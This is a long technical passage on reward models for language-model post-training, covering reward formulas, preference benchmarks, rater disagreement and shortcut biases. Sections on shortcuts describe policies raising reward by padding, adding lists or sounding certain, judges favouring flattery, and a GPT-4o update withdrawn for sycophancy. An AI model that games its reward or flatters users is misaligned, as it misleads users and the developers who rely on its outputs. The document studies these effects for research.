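Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, keep everything in one weighted sum. Before training, GPT-5 writes a rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model writes programs to check hard constraints such as length. During training, a judge marks the response against the rubric and separately rates it as a whole. If the prompt has constraints that a program can check, the reward is

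R = (rubric score + share of checks passed + α × overall rating) / (2 + α)

All three scores run from 0 to 1. The weight α declines steadily during training, so the broad judgement of quality counts most at the start. DeepSeek instead added its learned judgement of quality at the end.

The decline can change which response earns the higher reward. Suppose one response gets full marks from the judge but fails every programmed check, while another passes every check but gets 0.4 for both the rubric and the overall rating. When α is 1, the first earns 0.67 and the second 0.60, but when α is 0, they earn 0.50 and 0.70.

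All four models that Weng and colleagues trained improved at both writing and following constraints. Qwen3-4B rose from 83.4 to 86.5 on IFEval and from 59.4 to 79.8 on a creative writing benchmark. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 85.4 to 87.5 on IFEval and from 77.3 to 82.6 on the writing benchmark. These scores are compared only with the same models before training, so they support the combined reward but don't show which part of it mattered.

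Weng and colleagues report that the rubric, the overall rating and the programs were complementary in their ablations, which test the reward with parts removed. Their comparison of judges also supports combining them. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a scorer ranks the better response first, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 66.3 as a plain judge and 78.1 with the combined reward. Its largest gain, from 34.4 to 53.8, was on precise instructions, where programmed checks should help most. A stronger judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, gained less, from 80.0 to 85.1 overall and from 61.8 to 71.0 on precise instructions. Some of the improvement may come from GPT-5's knowledge, which reached the judges through the rubrics.

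## Checking a reward model against human preferences

A quality score belongs in the reward only if it matches what readers prefer. To check this, developers show people pairs of responses, ask which one they prefer, and count how often the reward model gives that response the higher score. The result depends heavily on who the people are and which responses they compare.

### Where the preferences come from

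One source of human preferences is paid raters who follow written guidelines. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents, reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's responses to real users' prompts. A contractor reads the prompt, sometimes with notes on the user's earlier conversations, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of responses. According to one guide, the style should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

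According to Cox, the contractors are also training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop describing itself as if it were human. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, a summary of the investigation, adds that ratings run from one to seven and that OpenAI wants fewer emojis and less "AI-speak".

Instructions like these help with pattern defects, because a rater who knows "AI-speak" can mark it down even in a single response. But the ratings then partly measure agreement with OpenAI's guidelines, and the rater is guessing what somebody else wanted. They don't take into account the preferences of a user who likes emojis. Developers can turn such ratings into preference pairs by treating a response rated 6 as preferred to one rated 4, although OpenAI may use them differently.

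The information and tools that raters have also affect the reward model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators check preference data in three ways and trained a reward model on each set of results. The starting model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the average rose to 71.4. Giving them notes on the task and on what a good response needed raised it to 72.1. Under the full protocol, annotators also had to look up facts with a search engine and have code run before judging it, and the average reached 74.2. The last gain probably came more from better judgements of correctness than of style, because a search engine helps annotators check facts but not judge how well a response is written.

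Public votes are another source of human preferences. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors send a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the reply they prefer. Voters know what their own prompts were for, but nobody checks whether they noticed mistakes in the replies.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses upvotes from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where users post stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so the researchers paired two stories only if the newer one had more upvotes. They also required at least 10 upvotes per story and a clear difference between the two totals. The longer story won in 65.25% of the resulting pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 older pairs for training.

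Filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy on the balanced test. Training on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but no balancing for length raised accuracy to 70%. The much smaller filtered set gave better results than either. Upvotes are still an imperfect record of taste because people also vote for social reasons, and Fein and colleagues cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated.

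### What pairwise accuracy measures

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred:

accuracy = (number of pairs with r(preferred) > r(rejected)) / (number of pairs)

On the Reddit pairs before balancing, guessing would have scored 50%, but always choosing the longer story would have scored about 65%. A reward model that scored 70% on those pairs might therefore be using little information beyond length. On the balanced pairs, always choosing the longer story would score 50%.

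Accuracy also has a margin of error. For an accuracy a measured on n independent pairs, the usual 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

A score of 75% on 500 pairs has a margin of about 4 points either way. On 2,480 pairs, the margin is 1.7 points.

When two reward models are tested on the same preference pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree help show which is more accurate. Suppose one model scores 75% and another 72% on 500 pairs, and they disagree on 95 of them. The first is right on 55 of these and the second on 40. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the three-point lead is weak evidence that the first is better.

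Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A model that scores the right response 0.01 higher is counted the same as one that scores it 5 higher, although the size of the gap affects GRPO's advantages. A pairwise test also can't show that a model fails to detect a stock phrase if the phrase appears in both responses.

Nor does accuracy show whether a judge that writes critiques, like Writing-Zero's, had good reasons for its verdict. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained judges on 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 came with critiques written by people. From these critiques, one helper model learned to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another compared the judge's critique with the list. The critique's score was

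q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points it got right, u the number it missed or covered only partly, and e the number it got wrong. A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. A judge with the right verdict earned 1 plus a weighted share of q, while a judge with the wrong verdict earned nothing for its critique.

The researchers also trained a judge, built on Google's Gemma 3 12B, without q in its reward. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, its accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 77.7% for the judge trained with q. But 26% of its correct verdicts came with an unreliable critique, compared with 17% for the other judge. GPT-5.5 assessed reliability by checking whether each critique shared the main argument of the human one. A developer who looked only at accuracy on HelpSteer3 would have seen little difference between the two judges.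 On five of the six other benchmarks, the judge trained without q was 2 to 4 points less accurate.

### The limit set by disagreement

No reward model can match every rater when the raters disagree with one another. Suppose any two raters agree on 73% of pairs. In the simplest model, each rater independently sides with the majority with the same probability p on every pair. Two raters then agree when both side with the majority or both go against it:

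agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For 73% agreement, p is about 0.84, so a model that always predicts the majority preference would match one rater's labels about 84% of the time. A model could expect to do better only if it had learned that rater's personal preferences.

Real pairs vary in difficulty, which lowers the limit. Suppose all raters agree on half of the pairs and, in effect, toss a coin on the other half. Two raters then agree on 75% of pairs. The formula would put the limit at 85%, but the best possible score is 75%, because no model can predict the coin tosses. In general, the limit lies between the agreement rate and the value from the formula, so 73% agreement implies a limit between 73% and 84%.

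Combining several raters' votes raises the limit. If three raters judge each pair and p is 0.84, the majority of the three matches the wider majority with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.93

Agreement among Lv and colleagues' experts was 71.4%, so by the same reasoning the best possible score against their majority labels is between 71% and 92%. The learned rubrics scored 66%, which leaves some room for improvement even if the best possible score is 71%.

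The limit also depends on what people are judging. The experts who ranked Word layouts for DocReward had a κ of 0.834, which corresponds to about 92% agreement if both verdicts are equally common. That puts the limit between 92% and 96%, well above the reward model's 82.3%. The copy-editors who labelled texts as "slop" agreed at about the level of chance, so their labels reflected almost no shared taste for a model to predict.

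### Tests based on right and wrong responses

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a widely used kind of test from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased messages from chatbot users. For most prompts, the scorer sees one good response and three bad ones and must give the good one the highest score. Guessing therefore scores 25%. The final score is the average over six domains, shown here with the results of the top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B:

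| Domain | Prompts | What the good response does | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as appropriate | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the prompt and not a slightly different one | 98.4 |
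| Ties | 102 | Gives any of several correct answers | 81.2 |

This model averaged 84.1, compared with 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5 for Claude Opus 4, both used as judges. These results are from 2025, so newer models may do better.

Accuracy on a choice of four responses isn't directly comparable with pairwise accuracy. If a reward model had a 75% chance of scoring the good response above each of three bad ones, and the comparisons were independent, it would rank the good response first only 42% of the time. The real figure would usually be higher, because a good response that outscores one bad response is more likely to outscore the others. Even so, 84% on a choice of four is harder to reach than 84% on pairs.

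The Ties domain instead uses prompts with several right answers, such as one that asks for a colour of the rainbow. A scorer that gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.7 and "brown" 1.0 passes, because both right answers beat the wrong one and the gap between "green" and "brown" is larger than the gap between "red" and "green". If "red" scored 3.0, the order would still be correct but the preference for "red" would be too strong. Training on that scorer would strongly reward a policy for answering "red" every time, and this repetition would turn a harmless answer into a pattern defect.

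The other five domains depend little on human taste. Programs checked whether responses followed precise instructions, and two language models had to agree on whether a response was factually accurate. Malik and colleagues preferred such labels because people's choices are subjective. As a result, no domain tests whether a scorer can pick the better written of two correct, relevant responses. The Focus domain comes closest, but its bad responses are off-topic or otherwise fail to answer the prompt.

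RM-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, does vary the style. In its easy pairs, the correct response also has the more elaborate style. In normal pairs, both responses have the same style, and in hard pairs the incorrect response is the more elaborate one. Liu and colleagues give results for many scalar models, including these:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
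| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

A scorer that ignored style would have about the same accuracy in all three columns. The first two models did worse than guessing on the hard pairs, so they chose the elaborate wrong response more often than the plain right one. The best model in the table largely avoided this mistake. But RM-Bench treats style only as a distraction, so a scorer that can't judge writing quality could still get a perfect score.

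### Agreement with public votes

Liu and colleagues also tested the Skywork-Reward-V2 models on PPE Preference, which uses votes from Chatbot Arena. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% for the smallest model to 77.3% for the best standard one, and an experimental version with extra training data reached 79.8%. GPT-4o scored 67.7% as a judge, and the best earlier scalar models that they list, with 70 billion parameters, scored 64.2%.

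The new models are ordinary scalar models fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, and none has more than 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the training data, 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. In a trial on a small part of the pool, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3.

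The best standard model scored 77.3% on the public votes, its lowest score across seven benchmarks, compared with 92.8% on RM-Bench and 96.4% on the original RewardBench. The labels may explain the difference. Each one records a single visitor's choice, so if visitors agreed with one another 73% of the time, 77.3% could already be close to the highest score a model could get.

A high score on one benchmark can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that, among 31 open reward models, an increase from about 80 to more than 90 on the original RewardBench did not consistently come with better results on newer tests. Of the top 20 models on the original benchmark, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

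### Creative writing with correctness held equal

A developer who already checks correctness mainly needs to know whether the reward model can rank correct responses. *WritingPreferenceBench*, the dataset from *Beyond Correctness*, comes close to testing this. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in 51 categories, from slogans to eulogies. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.

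Eleven experts with eight hours of training then scored the texts from 0 to 3. A 3 meant original work fit for publication, and a 2 meant competent but predictable writing. A text got a 1 if, for example, it put a subheading on every paragraph or used words like "quantum" outside science. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the pairs, gives a median text length of about 2,179 tokens.

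Seven reward models had the following accuracies:

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
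| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The paper's abstract contrasts 52.7% for scalar models with 81.8% for generative ones. The first figure is an average over four models and two languages, while the second is the best generative model's score in its better language. Averaged the same way, the generative models score about 65%, so the gap is about 12 points rather than 29. Without RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, the generative average falls to 58%.

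The scalar average is also a poor measure of what the design can do. AceMath was built to score mathematics, and its English results match those of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B in every genre but one, which suggests a copying error in the table. RM-Mistral scored 62.6% in English with a margin of error of less than 3 points, so it was clearly better than chance.

*Beyond Correctness* also reports large differences between genres, with AceMath scoring only 18.2% on Chinese poetry, for example. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one-eleventh, which implies that there were only 11 pairs and that AceMath got 2 right. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time. With seven models and 16 combinations of genre and language, we should expect a few such results by chance.

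Fourteen language-model judges averaged 53.9%. Doubao-1.5-Pro did best in English, with 68.7%, while Claude 4 Opus scored 61.0% and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. Models that reason at length had no consistent advantage. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%, and three scored 17.4% each. The judges may share a taste in scripts that differs from the experts', but there were only about 23 pairs, so a few unusual ones could have misled all the judges.

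The control for length seems to have been loose. Among the English texts, the standard deviation of length was 1,802 for the preferred responses and 593 for the rejected ones. The length difference within pairs must therefore have a standard deviation of at least 1,200, so many pairs cannot have been closely matched. The table would be more useful if it included the score of a simple word-counting rule.

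### Stories that readers upvoted

Scalar models did much better on LitBench. Fein and colleagues trained several scorers on their 43,827 Reddit pairs and compared them with language models that had no special training:

| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained scalar model | 78% |
| Trained language model that answers "A" or "B" directly | 78% |
| Trained generative model that reasons first | 72% |
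| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |

In LitBench, the model that wrote out its reasoning did worse than the two that did not, whereas the pattern in WritingPreferenceBench was the reverse. It learned to reason from explanations by GPT-4.1, so it may have picked up unhelpful arguments. Together, the two benchmarks don't favour either design. They suggest that training on relevant human choices matters a great deal, since the scalar models in WritingPreferenceBench had general or mathematical training, while those in LitBench learned from stories on the same forum.

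That training may not carry over well to stories by language models. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 10 to 13 crowd workers compared each pair of stories that the scalar model rated best and worst. They chose the story rated best 57% of the time and the one rated worst 41%.

This margin is small for a comparison between the two extremes of a large set. The reward model may have misjudged the machine-written stories, or the workers may have disagreed so much that no scorer could have predicted their choices well. The average alone doesn't show which explanation is right. This result matters more for training than the 78%, because a policy's responses are closer to GPT-4.1's stories than to Reddit users' stories.

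### The same scorers on different tests

Comparisons between benchmarks often involve different models, which makes the gaps hard to interpret. Li and colleagues tested the same scorers on several benchmarks, including LitBench and WQ-Arena, a set of pairs about writing quality:

| Scorer | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | LitBench | WQ-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE-RM-4B | 73.4 | 70.8 | 79.5 | 57.4 | 52.8 |
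| UltraRM-13B | 74.6 | 53.1 | 57.2 | 69.8 | 59.1 |
| RM-R1-14B | 76.4 | 65.3 | 81.1 | 65.1 | 58.9 |
| UniRRM-14B | 79.1 | 72.7 | 82.7 | 63.1 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, untrained | 71.3 | 44.1 | 65.8 | 67.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, EnGRICH | 77.7 | 59.9 | 74.7 | 69.6 | 65.2 |

CE-RM-4B scored 22 points higher than UltraRM-13B on RM-Bench but 12 points lower on LitBench. UniRRM-14B scored highest on both correctness-based tests, but an untrained Gemma model outscored it on both writing tests. A developer who chose a reward model by its RewardBench 2 score could easily pick one of the weaker models for evaluating prose.

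Disagreement among readers could explain why scores on writing are lower overall, but not why the order of the scorers changes. It also doesn't fully explain the low scores on LitBench, where no scorer in this table reached 70% but the models that Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit stories reached 78%. The highest achievable accuracy must therefore be at least about 78%, so the scorers in the table missed preferences that a model could have learned.

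## What reward models mistake for quality

A reward model can miss qualities that readers value, as several scorers did with stories. It can also reward features that readers don't value. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of the preferred responses and 32% of the rejected ones.

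These figures don't show whether a reward model should credit lists. Readers may find lists easier to use, which would make them part of a response's quality. Or better chatbots may happen to use more lists, and readers may choose their responses for the content. In that second case, a reward model that credits lists would still predict votes fairly well, but a policy could raise its reward by splitting weak answers into bullet points. A *shortcut* is a feature that a reward model credits even though it doesn't itself make the response better.

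### Changing one feature at a time

To tell a shortcut from a real preference, researchers can write the same response in two ways and check whether the version people prefer is also the one the reward model scores higher. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones).

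They had a language model rewrite each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to take the feature out again. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any general effect of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers then calculated two figures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the exaggerated version

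miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the majority of raters disagree

The first figure is easy to misread. If 60% of readers prefer the list version of each response, a model that always chooses the list has a skew of 100%, even though it is making the best possible prediction. Equal skews can also mislead. If the model and the raters each choose the flattering version half the time, but on different prompts, their skews are equal even though they disagree on every prompt.

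Miscalibration avoids both problems, but it usually can't reach its ideal value of zero because raters disagree. Raters could also answer "tie", and the published formula counts a pair as a vote against the exaggerated version whenever that version lacks a majority.

Four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of pairs on average. The differences between features matter more than the average:

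- **Lists.** The models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs, but disagreed with people in only about 15%, because people usually chose it too.
- **Jargon and vagueness.** The models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs. Tossing a coin would have done better, so noise among the raters can't easily explain the result.
- **Sycophancy.** The models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but disagreed in about 41% of pairs.

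By this test, favoring jargon was an error, but favoring lists mostly was not, at least on short questions from Chatbot Arena.

Language models used as judges had a different weakness, a preference for flattery. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was excessively flattering.

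The test holds content fixed only approximately. In one of the paper's illustrations, a short answer about exercise mentions heart health, muscles and stress. The padded version adds jogging, cycling, a daily duration and a stress hormone, so a reader could reasonably prefer it for the extra information. The vague version of another answer drops specific claims about fat and inflammation, which is a loss of substance by the editor's test used earlier. A reward model that scores the vague version higher has made a more serious mistake than misjudging style.

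### How a small imbalance becomes a strong preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one response in a pair was structured as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

A lean of 54.4% seems too small to matter, but the Bradley-Terry loss can turn it into a firm rule. If jargon wins 54.4% of pairs that are otherwise equal, the best-fitting difference in score is

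ln(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18

The 0.18 bonus for jargon is small, and a large difference in accuracy would outweigh it, but it decides every pair of responses that differ only in jargon. Small bonuses also matter in GRPO, which often compares responses with nearly equal content.

The jargon may not have caused even the 54.4%. Experts' answers contain both technical terms and better information, so annotators may have chosen jargon-heavy responses in the training data for the information. On the controlled pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

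Zhang and colleagues tested how few pairs it takes to create such a preference. They started with up to 71,600 preference pairs, deleted those containing lists, and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the list version of a response 51% of the time. They then added pairs with the same text in both responses, labelling the version with a list as preferred:

| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | List version preferred |
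|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The first step was at most about 100 pairs, and 0.7% was at most about 500. Pairs that differ only in formatting train a formatting preference very efficiently, because nothing else in them can explain which response was preferred. The experiment also made the preference easier to learn by first removing every pair in which a list might have lost. Real preference data contains such pairs, so it would probably take more than 100 formatting-only pairs to shift a model this far.

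The same researchers measured existing models on 200 pairs per feature. They took responses that contained the feature and removed it:

| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
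| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |

Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the mark of an unbiased model. That is a stricter standard than agreement with people, and they did not ask people to judge these pairs. Readers may well prefer some bold text, and a link can contain useful information. The table is better evidence that the scorers have strong preferences that conflict with one another. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the version with an emoji, while FsfairX nearly always rejected it, so at least one of them must be far from readers' preferences.

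### What persists in strong reward models

These experiments mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer reward models and an older one built on a small network called DeBERTa. The newer ones include the Skywork-Reward-V2 model that led RewardBench 2. Most of the tests use questions with known answers, which give a firmer standard than taste because a right answer should score higher than a wrong one regardless of style.

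The length test paired wrong solutions to school maths problems with right ones that were either concise, averaging 171 words, or padded, averaging 477. The DeBERTa model had the familiar bias towards padded solutions. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias. They chose the right solution less often when it was long, sometimes preferring a short wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a bias towards length, and apparently overcorrected.

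The test of confidence compared "The answer is X" with a version that began by admitting uncertainty. When the answer was wrong, every model scored the direct version higher, although a hedged mistake is less likely to mislead a reader. Adding the hedge to the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. Training on such a reward would encourage a policy to sound certain regardless of how likely its answer was to be correct.

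For agreement with the user, the researchers kept only questions that the reward model already answered correctly. They then added a user's suggestion to the prompt and recorded how often the model gave its highest score to the suggested answer:

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
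| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | over 99% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

An ideal model would accept 0% of wrong suggestions and 100% of right ones. AllenAI's model best fits the description of sycophancy, since it accepted almost every right suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones. DeBERTa's results look more like confusion, since it rejected 40% of right suggestions on questions it had answered correctly without help.

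The last bias is for or against phrasing typical of particular language models. Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model, per byte of text, and subtracted the median for nine others. A high result means that the response reads more like that model's writing than the others'. They then correlated this result with the reward. The absolute correlation averaged only about 0.1 across ten language models, but for individual models the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative.

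This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the other three results because the researchers did not hold content fixed, and text typical of a stronger model may also be better. If the effect is real, though, a reward model could reward a policy for writing like a particular model family, which would be hard to notice from a single response.

### Balancing the training data

One remedy is to change the pairs so that the shortcut no longer predicts the preferred response. For example, LitBench's developers dropped pairs until long and short responses won equally often. Zhang and colleagues warn that deleting every pair with an unwanted feature discards much of the data and produces a weaker reward model.

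Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs instead. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature and asked GPT-4o to insert it into the rejected response. Each new pair teaches the model to prefer the original chosen response to one with, say, added jargon. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. It fell by 3.4 points for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

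The two increases follow from the design of the added pairs. The response with the feature always loses, so training teaches the reward model to penalize lists. But people liked the lists, and the reward models already matched that preference closely before the correction. A correction should therefore aim for the human rate of preference, which may be far from 50%, so the developer has to measure that rate first.

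### Fitting and subtracting the effect of length

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and adjust its scores. The first step is to score a large set of responses and fit a line that predicts the score from length, ideally together with other features. The second is to subtract the part of the score that length predicts:

corrected score = r − g × length

Here g is the fitted increase in score per unit of length. If g is 0.5 per 100 words, a 300-word response drops from 3.0 to 1.5 and a 100-word response drops from 2.2 to 1.7, so the shorter one now ranks higher.

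The method assumes that length adds nothing of value. If longer responses in the sample really were better, subtracting the effect of length removes credit they deserved. It also matters whether the line relating length to score describes differences between prompts or within them. A request for an essay gets longer responses than a request for a date and may also get higher scores, but GRPO uses only the differences within a prompt.

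Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found this problem in a more flexible version of the method, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025. Across all prompts in AlpacaEval, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction.

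### Removing a direction inside the model

A scalar reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its internal state, or hidden state, h. Fein and colleagues change h before the model computes that sum. To find the direction associated with length, they average the hidden states of padded right answers and subtract the average for concise ones. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction p. They then remove that direction from every new hidden state:

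h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Setting α to 1 completely removes the component of h along p. For example, suppose h is (3, 4), p is (0, 1) and the score's weights are (1, 0.5). The score is 3 + 2 = 5 before the removal. Afterwards, h′ is (3, 0) and the score is 3.

Since the score no longer depends on p, the method works whether the model had been rewarding length or punishing it. It narrowed the gap between concise and padded answers in both the old and the new models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 solutions to maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

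The hedging bias could also be corrected, though the strength of the correction had to be chosen with some care. The researchers checked whether each reward model preferred high-confidence labels on the questions it answered correctly. Fully removing the hedging direction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, presumably because the direction also held useful information about what the model knew.

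No setting of the method reduced agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss. This is understandable, because agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour, and telling the two cases apart requires knowing the answer.

### Style control in chatbot rankings

Rankings based on public votes face the same problem, since a chatbot can gain votes through length and formatting. In 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced *style control*, which adds terms for these features to the Bradley-Terry regression. In simplified form,

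P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ × d)

where s is a chatbot's strength, d is how much longer or more heavily formatted A's response is, and γ is the effect of that difference on votes. Each feature has its own d and γ. The regression estimates every s and γ together from the votes, and the ranking then uses only s.

Suppose A and B are equally strong, but A's responses are always one unit longer and γ is 0.4. A would win 60% of the votes. An ordinary ranking would place A 0.4 above B, while the length-controlled ranking would rank them equally.

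Style control estimates how chatbots would rank if they all wrote at the same length with the same formatting. It doesn't show that voters were wrong to prefer the longer responses. If a chatbot writes more because it covers more of the question, the regression may attribute part of the benefit of that coverage to length.

### When correcting one shortcut strengthens another

The main objection to all these repairs is that shortcuts are correlated, so removing one may lead the policy to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* and support it with a theory and separate experiments.

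A small example illustrates the theory. Suppose a reward gives one point per unit of length and one per unit of confidence. In the policy's current writing, both features follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and c is their covariance, which is negative if longer answers tend to be more hedged. With the KL penalty set to 1, the best policy has an average confidence that is higher by 1 + c. If the developer removes the length term, the increase is 1 whatever c is:

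| Covariance, c | Rise in confidence with both terms | Rise in confidence without the length term |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

When a policy's longer answers are more hedged, rewarding length also encourages hedging, and removing the length reward doubles the rise in confidence. When longer answers are more confident, the same correction reduces the rise. All three rows use the same reward model and correction and differ only in the policy.

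The paper's first theorem generalises this point. The same reward model, correction and set of test responses can lead to four different outcomes, depending on the starting policy: a clean success, a success in which another shortcut grows, a substitution that brings no improvement, and an overcorrection that makes responses worse. No score computed on the test responses can distinguish these outcomes, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response, because the test data is the same in all four cases. This limit applies to pairwise accuracy and most reward model benchmarks.

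A second theorem shows that a developer can tell which of the four outcomes occurred by training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then measuring true quality and every relevant shortcut in both. This is almost true by definition, since the paper defines the outcomes by those measurements. In practice nobody has a measure of true quality or a complete list of shortcuts, so a developer can rule out substitution only among the features they measured.

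The theory proves that substitution can happen undetected. How often it happens is a question for experiments. In the main one, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a Skywork reward model's score, minus a penalty for each token. They compared no penalty with two strengths, using four random seeds each:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
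| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the damage.

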